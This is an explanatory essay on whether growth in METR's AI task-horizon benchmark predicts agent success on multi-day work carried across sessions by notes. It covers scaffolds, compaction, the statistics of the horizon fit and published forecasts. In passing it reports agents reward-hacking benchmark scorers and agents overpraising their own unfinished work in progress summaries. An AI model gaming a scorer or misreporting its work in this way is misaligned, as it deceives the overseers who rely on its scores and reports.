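# Does the growth of AI task horizons predict success on multi-day work that depends on notes?

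## Sessions, notes and the forecast in question

An AI agent is a large language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Researchers often measure how capable agents are by the length of task they can complete, where length means the time a human expert would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the research organisation METR updates as it measures new models, reports that this length has grown exponentially since 2019 on software tasks. Agents attempt these tasks in one run from start to finish. Much human work instead lasts for days or weeks, and people stop and return to it, guided by what they did before. An agent doing such work has to rely on what it wrote down earlier. Whether the trend in task length also predicts success on this work is an open question, and the answer depends first on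 what an agent loses when it stops and starts again.

### What ends with a session

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It chooses each token based on the record so far: the instructions, its own earlier reasoning, the commands it has run and their output. The context window is the most text the model can take into account at once. Memory is part of the reason for this limit. A running model stores intermediate results for every token in the window, and in Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, these take 320 kilobytes per token, a figure the podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel gives in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026). A million tokens, roughly an hour of video, would therefore need about 320 gigabytes. Newer designs need less memory and windows have grown, but they are still limited.

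A model's general knowledge is stored elsewhere, in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training normally ends before release. After that, the developer runs the same weights for every customer, and using the model does not change them. In *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, Nathan Lambert, who writes about how developers train language models, contrasts this with continual learning, in which developers would keep updating a model from its use. A few products already do this in a narrow way. Cursor Tab, a code-completion model, uses more than 400 million requests a day to learn which suggested edits programmers accept, but it learns the same thing from all of them. One customer's project provides far too little data for that kind of update.

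An agent can still get better as it works, because the record of its work is part of its input. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, describes writing an essay with a model. The model's suggestions were bad for the first four paragraphs. Patel then rewrote a paragraph and showed the model the result, and its suggestions for the next paragraph were good. The model's weights did not change, so the improvement lasted only as long as the record did.

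A session is a stretch of work in which the agent keeps its own working record. The next session begins without that record, so anything that existed only there is lost, such as the approaches that failed, the reason for an odd-looking choice, or a preference the user mentioned once. The work itself survives, whether it is code, a half-finished spreadsheet or an email already sent. Notes also survive. Notes, also called external memory, are text, files or database entries that an agent writes in one session so that a later one can read them. The move from one session to the next is called a handoff.

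### A scaffold for work over many sessions

The software around a model, which engineers call a scaffold or harness, controls when a session ends and what the next session receives. *Agent Harness Design* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, lists its parts as the loop in which the model runs, the tools, context management and guardrails.

*Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, a November 2025 post by Anthropic, describes a simple scaffold. If a user asks for a working copy of a chat website, an agent that starts building at once is likely to run out of context partway through. According to *Initializer + Coding Agent*, a developer's guide to the same scaffold, such an agent typically leaves behind a login form that works, half a message list, a reminder in the middle of a file to connect something later, and a confident summary of its work.

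The scaffold's first session, the initializer, prepares the ground for the others. It breaks the request down into a list of features. It writes a script, init.sh, for setting up and starting the application, and a file named claude-progress.txt, where later sessions will log their work. It also saves a first version in git, the standard system for keeping successive versions of code with a message attached to each. Then the session ends and its record goes. Every later session follows the same round:

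1. It reads the git history, the progress file and the feature list.
2. It starts the application and checks that what earlier sessions built still works.
3. It picks the unfinished feature with the highest priority and works on that one alone.
4. It tests the feature.
5. It saves the new version in git, writes an update in the progress file and leaves the code in a clean state.

Working on one feature at a time makes a session less likely to end in the middle of a change, which is about the hardest thing to hand over. The check at the start guards against errors in the notes. *Harness design for long-running application development*, a March 2026 post by an Anthropic engineer, reports that agents tend to praise their own work even when a person would find it mediocre. A progress file written by the same agent may well contain the same overestimate, which a test of the running application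 can expose.

The March post also shows how quickly such designs change. The earlier scaffold ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it treated as the end of its context window, a tendency engineers named "context anxiety". They responded by clearing the window entirely and starting a fresh agent from a structured handoff. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly lacked the tendency, so the engineer dropped the resets and let each agent run as one continuous session. In the new scaffold, a planner expanded a prompt of one to four sentences into a specification, a generator wrote the code, and an evaluator clicked through the running application and filed bugs. When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer also stopped dividing the build into feature-sized sprints. A build of a music-production program then took about four hours and cost $124, with the generator working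 coherently for more than two of those hours. The evaluator still caught gaps, such as a record button that captured no sound from the microphone.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, a later post in the series, concludes that scaffolds in general contain assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these assumptions go out of date as models improve. This gives some support to the expectation that handoffs will matter less and less, because a better model made a whole class of them unnecessary. However, the build took four hours, and a week of work is much harder to fit in any context window.

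### One run, a compacted run and separate sessions

Long-running agents differ in what information the model can use when it takes its next step.

In an uninterrupted run, the whole record fits in the context window. The agent may lose coherence as the window fills, as Anthropic's engineers observed, but every failed attempt and instruction is still there word for word.

Compaction lets a run continue past its context window. The scaffold replaces the older part of the record with a summary and keeps the most recent work in full, and the same agent carries on. Information can be lost in the summary without anyone noticing. In an example from Patel's 2025 essay, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo an optimisation that had taken effort to find, because the summary left out the explanation for it.

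When work is split into separate sessions joined by notes, each new session starts with only its standing instructions, the notes and the current state of the work. Days may have passed, and other people may have changed the files. The notes therefore have to make sense to a reader who has seen none of the events behind them. Anthropic, introducing a piece on agent memory, says the difficulty is that the model must decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. The same difficulty arises with a compaction summary, but it is milder because the work continues at once and the latest steps are still in view.

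A run that the scaffold has compacted ten times still counts as one session under these definitions, because the agent never starts without a record. But a decision from the first hour now survives only in a summary of earlier summaries, so the run preserves it hardly better than a chain of sessions with short notes would. It may even preserve it less well, if the chain kept its notes in a file that nobody rewrote. Claude Code is among the scaffolds METR chooses from, and according to Patel, it compacted its record about every 30 minutes in mid-2025. Some benchmark results from "single runs" may therefore already include this kind of loss.

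A code repository that serves as its own record is harder to classify. The code is the state of the work and survives in any case, while the messages in its version history are notes. A new session can learn a good deal from both about what exists, and can confirm much of it by running tests. But an approach that an agent tried for three hours and abandoned may leave no trace in the files, so the next session tries it again. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each new problem makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed, so a repository that doesn't record failed attempts is a poor record of that work.

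Teams of agents can also share files. In Anthropic's March scaffold, the generator and the evaluator wrote to each other through shared files and agreed before each sprint on what would count as finished, which for one sprint meant 27 criteria. Each agent kept its own record during the exchange, so sharing files did not in itself end a session. But an agent that starts fresh from those files depends on them just as a Thursday session depends on Monday's notes, even if another agent wrote them and is still running. How much a team has to pass on varies with the work. If the pieces are independent, the agents need to share almost nothing, and a hundred of them can finish a large job without any of them doing a long task.

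### The forecast as an argument

An agent's time horizon is the task length, in human expert hours, at which a statistical model predicts that the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR estimates how long its tasks take skilled professionals, runs agents on the same tasks and fits a curve of success against length. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than how long the agent works, and an agent is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a single thousand-hour task. For work that a scaffold divides into sessions joined only by notes, the corresponding measure would be a multi-session horizon, the total task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

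The forecast in question moves from the first number to the second. Written out, it needs four premises:

1. The single-run horizon will keep doubling at its present rate (the trend premise).
2. A task's length in human hours captures what makes multi-day work hard (the length premise).
3. Handoffs add no loss, or a loss that shrinks as fast as horizons grow (the handoff premise).
4. Success on benchmarks carries over to real work (the transfer premise).

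Therefore success on multi-day work that depends on notes will follow the same doubling.

Handoff loss is the probability that a handoff drops or distorts something the whole task needs to succeed. The handoff premise requires this probability to shrink, because longer tasks tend to have more handoffs. If sessions stay the same length, a task twice as long has about twice as many handoffs, so the loss at each must fall by about half to keep the total risk the same. If sessions lengthen in proportion to tasks, the number of handoffs stays the same, and a constant loss at each is enough. So the premise is a claim about both note-writing and how long sessions will become.

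The conclusion is about the rate of growth, so it does not require the two horizons to be equal. If the multi-session horizon stayed at a quarter of the single-run horizon, multi-day work would trail the benchmark by two doublings, which is a little over a year if horizons double slightly less than twice a year. The forecast would still be right about the rate. It would be wrong if the ratio changed over time, which could happen in either direction, since scaffolds and note-taking might improve faster than the models' single-run performance. Showing that a premise is false therefore removes the support for the forecast but does not show that multi-day success will grow more slowly.

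### Who extrapolates and who doubts

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, extended the trend in January 2026. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, and growth at the rate since 2019 would have brought it to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's median guess was higher, at 24 hours, because there were signs that growth had sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. By March, she considered this forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026). The estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, though with an interval from 5.3 to 66. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026), describes capabilities as both rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

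Cotra's forecast is about the benchmark, so it needs only the trend premise. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do eight hours of an experienced employee's daily work, because the benchmark's tasks suit someone with little prior context, such as a new hire. Others do extend the trend to longer real work, usually in looser terms. Anthropic wrote in a March post that it expects models, roughly speaking, to work for longer and on more complex tasks as they improve. Patel attributes a stronger version to the leading laboratories, saying they are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks will produce a general ability to make progress on an open-ended problem for weeks, despite errors and ambiguity.

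Patel has also been a prominent doubter. In the 2025 essay, Patel argues that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements with practice, and that models cannot do this from one session to the next. The central analogy is a saxophone lesson in which the teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the instructions and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. Nobody learns the saxophone like this, however good the instructions become. Patel put even odds on an AI handling a small business's taxes from end to end by 2028, and on an AI being able by 2032 to learn a white-collar job as easily as a person does.

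The analogy fits some kinds of work better than others. Its students are all beginners, whereas a model starts every session with the skills it gained in training and lacks only what is specific to the job. The model is more like a stand-in doctor who takes over a ward from the charts. Charts record facts well, such as which drug the patient had and which test is still due, but they are poor at conveying a surgeon's touch or a feel for what a difficult patient will tolerate. Patel makes a similar distinction in expecting text summaries to be brittle outside software engineering, where so much of the work is already in text. The objection is therefore strongest where skill or taste builds up over days. For a project whose state fits into files and tests, the remaining concern is that the notes may be incomplete.

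In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argued that the laboratories were paying for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel, which would be an odd investment if a model that learns on the job like a person were close. In the June 2026 essay, Patel considers the opposing view more fully. New employees may need six months to become productive, but if six months of experience fitted into a context window, a model might not need any change to its weights. Patel replies that a record that grows with every token scales badly, and that people learn by compression, keeping a few insights and discarding the transcript. Patel looks instead to methods that would train the base model to make the same predictions without a session's record as it makes with the full record in context. In a footnote, Patel denies that a model can "accumulate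 new skills by passing yourself notes".

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects superintelligence by 2030, after estimating earlier in the year that it was most of a decade away or more. The new forecast is based on AI's series of results in mathematics and on the claim that AI research also has clear measures of success for agents to work toward. It does not depend on any improvement in notes. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still held that missing learning abilities make models less productive, and said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot do a video editor's job. On this view, automated research will eventually give models the kind of learning they lack. Until then, models could keep improving on single runs and still do poorly at work that lasts a month.

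## How the time-horizon trend is measured and how firm it is

The trend premise holds that the single-run horizon will keep doubling at its present rate. To measure that rate, METR estimates each model's horizon from the model's successes and failures on timed tasks, then fits a line through the horizons of successive models. An error that doubles every horizon doesn't change the doubling time, but an error that grows with task length does, because newer models succeed on longer tasks.

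### From timed tasks to a success curve

METR researchers introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using 170 tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, which METR released in January 2026, uses 228. Most are software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity problems from a collection called HCAST. Another 66 are much shorter, and five come from RE-Bench, where the agent has to optimise machine-learning code.

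METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks against the clock, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) put the typical number of attempts at about four per task. METR takes a task's length to be the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight has a length of four hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate.

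Each agent then attempts every task about six to eight times, and a program scores each run as a pass or a fail. METR also looks for reward hacks, which are runs where the agent satisfied the scoring program without doing the task, and several people review these before METR changes a score. Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the task's length in human time. METR fits h and β to the agent's results. The 50% horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. The exponent β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of failure (the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding) are (t/h)^β, so doubling a task's length multiplies those odds by 2^β.

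An 80% chance of success means odds of failure of one to four. Setting (t/h)^β equal to 1/4 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

If an agent has a 50% horizon of h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, which is close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, its 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. That is a tenth of the 50% horizon. The same curve predicts success on about 70% of attempts at three-hour tasks and 30% of attempts at 48-hour tasks. With the same h but β = 1, the 80% horizon would be three hours. The 99% horizon for β = 0.6 would be about 20 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a single broken task could change the result.

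A 50% success rate could mean that an agent succeeds on half its attempts at any given task, or that it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. In practice, agents show a mixture of the two. When GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, METR found that it always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. Across all agents, Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs on the same task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. A second attempt is therefore less likely to succeed after a failure than the 50% figure suggests, and six runs on one task are much less informative than one run on each of six tasks.

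The explanation for why task length predicts success is partly conjecture. METR's announcement of its 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* says that agents usually have the skills for single steps but struggle to string many of them together. The logistic curve does not depend on this or any other mechanism. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and compares the logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially with human time, as it would if an agent ran a constant risk of failure per hour of task. Models ranked alike under both curves, and their horizons were of the same order of magnitude. A good fit therefore does little to show why agents fail on long tasks.

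### Runs that outgrow the context window

METR limits the tokens and time each run can use. Its benchmark measures only uninterrupted runs unless the scaffolds compact runs that outgrow the context window.

METR's simplest scaffold, ReAct, repeats a cycle in which the agent takes an action and sees the result. Triframe adds an advisor, a subagent that works on strategy before every action. METR has also measured models in Claude Code, which compacts its record, and in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. With Time Horizon 1.1, METR moved its evaluations to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute that also offers compaction. According to UK AISI's *Compaction*, the default threshold for compaction is 90% of the context window. A summary then replaces the conversation, except for the system message and the original input. Evaluators can also have Inspect warn the agent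 beforehand so that the agent can save material to a memory tool, though this setting is off by default. METR's use of Inspect does not by itself show that a particular run involved compaction, because evaluators choose whether to use it.

The measurements in Claude Code show that METR's method is not restricted to a single context window. They also give a rough idea of how much the scaffold matters. METR (2026) compared its default scaffolds with Claude Code for Opus 4.5 and with Codex for GPT-5, and found that neither product did better. However, METR's January time-horizon estimates were about five hours for Opus 4.5 and three and a half hours for GPT-5, and agents usually work several times faster than people, so many of the runs may have been too short for compaction to matter much. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about tasks that take a week.

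Changing the infrastructure also had only modest effects. When METR ran five models on the original tasks in both Inspect and its older system, Vivaria, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 164 minutes in Inspect and 122 in Vivaria, while GPT-4o's was 6 minutes in Inspect and 9 in Vivaria. All the Inspect estimates were within the earlier confidence intervals.

So the horizon is best understood as a measure of uninterrupted runs, with some compacted runs mixed in. How many depends on the model and the scaffold. If models are getting better at working from their own summaries, the trend may already include some of that improvement. The improvement would probably help with notes too, but the benchmark contains no handoffs.

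### Estimates of the doubling time

METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, using only models that were the most capable when they came out. It estimates the horizons themselves without using release dates. The table gives the results, with 95% intervals for the shorter periods where METR provides them.

| Published | Tasks | Period | Doubling time |
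|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months |
| January 2026 | 228 | since 2019 | 196 days |
| January 2026 | 228 | since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| January 2026 | 228 | since 2024 | 89 days |
| November 2026 | longer tasks added | recent models | 3.6 months (2.1 to 4.9) |

METR rounds the doubling time of 196 days to seven months. Its January estimate of the trend since 2019 uses results from the original task suite for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR did not retest those three models.

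Progress has clearly been faster in recent years. The interval for models since 2023 excludes seven months, and so does the interval from November. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found an acceleration on three measures of capability, including METR's time horizon. These measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks. If much of the acceleration came from using more computing power for this kind of training, it could also fade once developers can no longer increase that computing power so quickly.

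The rate also depends on the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, the original suite gave a doubling time of 165 days, and Time Horizon 1.1 shortened it to 131. In the release announcement, METR attributes the change to the revised tasks, which steepened the trend by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR considers the new suite an improvement but accepts that it measures a slightly different quantity, since there was no strict rule for which tasks to include.

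By February 2026, the best models could do nearly all the tasks in the expanded suite, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described it as nearly saturated. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR needed longer tasks to continue the series.

Kinniment and colleagues added such tasks in November and found a doubling time of 3.6 months (95% interval 2.1 to 4.9 months). In a news report on the update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) says that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The new doubling time is close to the earlier estimates for recent models, which is some evidence that the fast rate was not just a feature of the old suite. But the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates.

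The case for expecting the growth to continue is empirical. In 2025 METR found that an exponential curve fitted models from 2019 onward much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR did not fit an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, because the early part of such a curve looks exponential and small differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. A good exponential fit therefore doesn't rule out a later slowdown or indicate when one would happen.

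### How firm the individual horizons are

The main weakness is the small number of long tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 includes 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR has human completion times for only five of them, and no task is longer than 30 hours. Even a horizon well within the range of task lengths can be very uncertain. For example, METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

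In March 2026 METR published a note on how much its time-horizon estimates depend on the data and the statistical model. It concluded that the selection of tasks was the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was just under 12 hours on the full suite but 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. The difference came almost entirely from a handful of optimisation problems in RE-Bench, several of which Opus 4.6 solved on every attempt although Opus 4.5 had usually failed them. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at optimisation problems.

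Failing very short tasks can raise a model's measured 50% horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, but models occasionally fail them. A few such failures flatten the fitted curve, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. METR's original fitting procedure also mistakenly penalized steep curves, and correcting this reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

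METR found that reasonable alternative curves for Opus 4.6 lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. In METR's tests, the version that best predicted results left out of the fit used the same slope, β, for all models. Estimating a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information. This matters to anyone who wants reliable success on long work, because the 80% horizon depends directly on β.

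Human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths are especially likely to be too long. If a task recorded as 20 hours really takes eight, an agent that solves it gets credit for a 20-hour task. METR calculated that Opus 4.6's horizon would be about 7 hours 38 minutes if the human times were exact, using a method that adds artificial noise and then extrapolates back to none. It regards this figure as very uncertain and could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. In a simpler test, METR treated every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15%.

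There is also an error in the opposite direction, because METR averages only the times of people who succeed and so may underestimate how long difficult tasks take. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

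The doubling time was much steadier, changing by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. This makes sense because if every task really takes twice as long as recorded, every model's horizon doubles and the ratio between an old model and a new one stays the same. But ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the recorded times too short mainly for the long tasks. Correcting that error would raise the newest models' horizons most and shorten the doubling time. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

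### Whether each doubling is equally hard

METR's curve also assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises by the same amount with each doubling of the time humans take to do it. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models, using item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. In their version, the log-odds of success depend on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, and difficulty can rise with human time along a flexible curve.

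Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder than tasks that take two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose with task length about as METR assumes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold increase. The new curves had better point scores than a version of METR's model on all 12 measures of prediction on unseen tasks. Most of the gain was for models from the GPT-4 period, with horizons of two to 15 minutes. The different curves nearly coincided for the strongest models, so recent horizons change very little.

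Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of each model's ability, when put on METR's scale, matched METR's horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own horizon estimates did. METR's trend may therefore reflect a general ability on this kind of task, which METR converts to hours by assuming a straight-line relationship. That conversion is roughly right up to 30 hours, except in the flat stretch, but it is not guaranteed to hold for longer tasks.

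If difficulty is flat again between 40 and 400 hours, perhaps because projects of that length divide easily into smaller ones, a small gain in ability could extend the horizon across the whole range in a few months. If difficulty instead rises steeply, because longer projects depend more on remembering earlier work, the horizon could almost stop growing while models continued to improve. The data behind this analysis stop at 30 hours, so they cannot settle which is more likely. METR's November suite includes longer tasks, but most of their human times are estimates, so they are weak evidence. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of difficulty against human time alongside any new horizons so that such changes are visible.

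### Extrapolating the line

In Cotra's January 2026 forecast, the projected time horizon depends heavily on the choice of doubling time. If the horizon was five hours in mid-January, the doubling time since 2019 gives about 17 hours by the end of the year, the one since 2023 gives about 32, and the one since 2024 gives about 76. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, between the first two. Within weeks, METR published an estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, already half of Cotra's median.

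Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but the results behind it were hard to dismiss. Of 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra raised the forecast for the end of 2026 to more than 100 hours on tasks like METR's, but doubted that METR could build tasks to measure a horizon that long.

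If a working week is 40 hours, the November results reached the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast almost two months early. The January median was too low, but the revised forecast now looks too high, at least for public models. Going from 40 to 100 hours takes 1.3 doublings, or almost three months even at the fastest rate in METR's interval. The comparison is rough because the November suite includes different tasks. Counting back from 40 hours in early November at one doubling every 3.6 months gives seven hours for February, when Opus 4.6 came out. That is well below METR's published 12 hours for that model but close to the noise-corrected estimate, so part of the jump that led Cotra to revise the forecast may have been measurement error.

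By the same arithmetic, the time needed to reach a longer horizon is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings, which is log₂(target horizon/current horizon). Going from 40 hours to 200 hours, or five working weeks, takes 2.3 doublings. Kinniment and colleagues' own naive extrapolation reaches 200 hours in July 2027. The table starts from 40 hours at the beginning of November 2026 and varies only the doubling time.

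| Doubling time | Basis | Horizon reaches 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months | fast end of the November interval | late March 2027 |
| 3.6 months | November estimate | mid-July 2027 |
| 4.9 months | slow end of the November interval | mid-October 2027 |
| 196 days | trend since 2019 | late January 2028 |

An error in the starting point matters about as much. If the horizon in November was 20 hours, reaching 200 takes one more doubling, which moves the date from July to the end of October 2027 at the November rate. If it was 80 hours, the date is late March 2027. Combining the low starting point with the slow end of the interval gives March 2028, and combining the high starting point with the fast end gives January 2027. These two dates are more extreme than the ends of a proper joint interval would be, because they assume that both errors shift the date in the same direction.

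These dates all fall within about 14 months of each other, so a 200-hour horizon, as the benchmark measures it, is likely fairly soon unless growth slows sharply or difficulty rises much faster on longer tasks. It will be hard to check whether a model has reached it, because timing four people on a single 200-hour task would take 800 hours of skilled work, and METR would need many such tasks. The human times will probably remain estimates, and METR's experts were often wrong by a factor of two or more on tasks short enough to time.

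## What a task's length in human hours says about its need for memory

Even if horizons reach 200 hours on schedule, that would predict success on five weeks of stop-and-start work only under the length premise, which is that human hours capture what makes such work hard. Two projects can take a person equally long but differ greatly in how much that person has to remember from one day to the next.

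### Coherent tasks

METR wants each task to be a coherent, self-contained unit of work that is hard to split into independent pieces. This rules out a set of a thousand one-hour math problems. It also rules out searching ten million words of text for a few facts, because many copies of a model could read different parts at once. In a task that qualifies, later steps depend on earlier ones.

This gives some support to the premise that longer tasks need more memory, because an agent can't finish such a task without using its earlier results. But the definition doesn't specify how much of those results the later steps need or where the agent can find them. For example, a bricklayer working on the fourth storey can see the third, but a negotiator needs memory or notes to know what the other side conceded last week.

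In a September 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein describes a task's length as something like the number of actions it requires, leaving expertise aside, but admits that this is hard to pin down. One of METR's long tasks is to find two inputs that produce the same output under a modified version of MD5, an old hashing algorithm. Rein thinks this task is hard more because it takes expertise than because it has many successive steps. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raises the related worry that people who can solve a certain kind of differential equation may need about as long for it as others need to multiply two two-digit numbers by hand, although the equation takes far more background knowledge. Tasks of equal length can also differ in how much memory they require. Counting actions doesn't show this difference, because the count leaves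 out how many earlier actions each one depends on.

### Two tasks of 40 hours

Suppose an agent has to translate a library for processing survey data from one programming language to another. The old code is complete and comes with 900 tests. Later modules call earlier ones, so the task is coherent, and a skilled newcomer would need 40 hours for it. An agent that starts afresh on Thursday without Wednesday's notes loses only a few minutes, because it can run the tests, see that 610 pass and go on to the next failure.

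Now suppose the agent has to build an appointment system for a small clinic, which would also take a skilled newcomer 40 hours. On Monday the owner mentions that members of a family often share one phone number. On Tuesday the agent tries the cheapest scheduling service and rejects it because it merges any two customers with the same number. Nothing in the code records either event. On Thursday the owner asks for lower running costs, and the agent, now in a new session, finds the same service and adopts it. Every test passes because the patients in the tests all have different numbers.

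Both tasks are 40 hours long. In an uninterrupted run, an agent might do equally well on both, since the owner's remark and the failed trial would still be in its record. If a scaffold divides the work into five sessions, the translation hardly suffers, but success on the clinic's system depends on whether the agent noted the remark and the trial, which would take two sentences. More room for notes wouldn't help, because the hard part is recognising on Monday that a remark about phone numbers will matter on Thursday. A task depends on memory when a later session needs information that it cannot recover from the work itself.

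Human times don't show this difference because people remember. Someone who spent a week on the clinic's system would still know about the phone numbers each morning. If the same person forgot everything overnight and had only a notebook, the translation would still take about 40 hours, while the clinic's system might take 60 or go wrong. In its original study, METR paid testers for up to eight hours on a task, so the recorded times probably include few cases of anyone returning the next day.

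### Newcomers and insiders

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a later version of METR's original paper, defines context as information that experienced employees use but that most outside experts lack and the task description omits. Someone who maintains a software package may remember similar bugs, know where in the code to look, and know whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch to a thorough repair. METR chooses tasks that need little context, which is fair to both the agents and the human testers. As a result, its tasks need much less context than the average task in the middle of a larger project, which is the kind of task that makes up the fourth day of a week's work.

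Kwa and colleagues roughly estimated how much context speeds up work, using five real issues in one of METR's code repositories. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to resolve them as the repository's maintainers. A maintainer fixed an error about a missing file in 5 minutes, and a contractor needed 81. The description of another issue was little more than a note that a statistical procedure did not reweight runs. A maintainer resolved it in 20 minutes. A contractor spent 113, and the solution still needed changes before the maintainers could accept it. Three AI models from 2024 did about as well on the issues as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

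A new session starts with about as little context as the contractor had, apart from what is in the notes. In both examples the newcomer needed roughly an extra hour and a half. If getting oriented takes that long regardless of the job's length, it adds less than 4% to a 40-hour job that a person does in one go. Five sessions that each start without context would repeat it five times, adding about seven hours, or 18%. Agents read much faster than people, so the lost time may not matter. The contractor's faulty solution to the second issue is a bigger concern, because a worker without the context can finish the job and still get it wrong. Two issues are little evidence, and maintainers may also be faster for reasons other than context.

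The choice of human tester may affect the slope of the trend as well as its level. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real issues from open-source projects, they found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The SWE-bench Verified times are estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code, and they are shorter than the contractors' times mainly on the easiest tasks. This makes weak models look worse than they would on the contractors' times, which shortens the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for the faster rate.

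### Messy tasks, human reviewers and judgment

Kwa and colleagues list five other ways METR's tasks differ from real work: a program scores every task, no other agents take part, resources are rarely scarce, a single mistake seldom ruins the result, and the environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it. Several of these differences reduce the need for memory. A scoring program can check only the requirements its author anticipated, so a preference that a client mentions halfway through cannot affect the score. If nobody else touches the files, old notes stay accurate. When a mistake does little harm, an agent that has forgotten why it rejected an option can try it and reject it again.

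Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, including scarce resources, novelty and a changing environment, to see whether such differences affect the results. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. So a difficulty that human hours don't measure can lower horizons without slowing their growth. This may not hold for the need for memory, because a task can be messy without requiring anyone to remember much.

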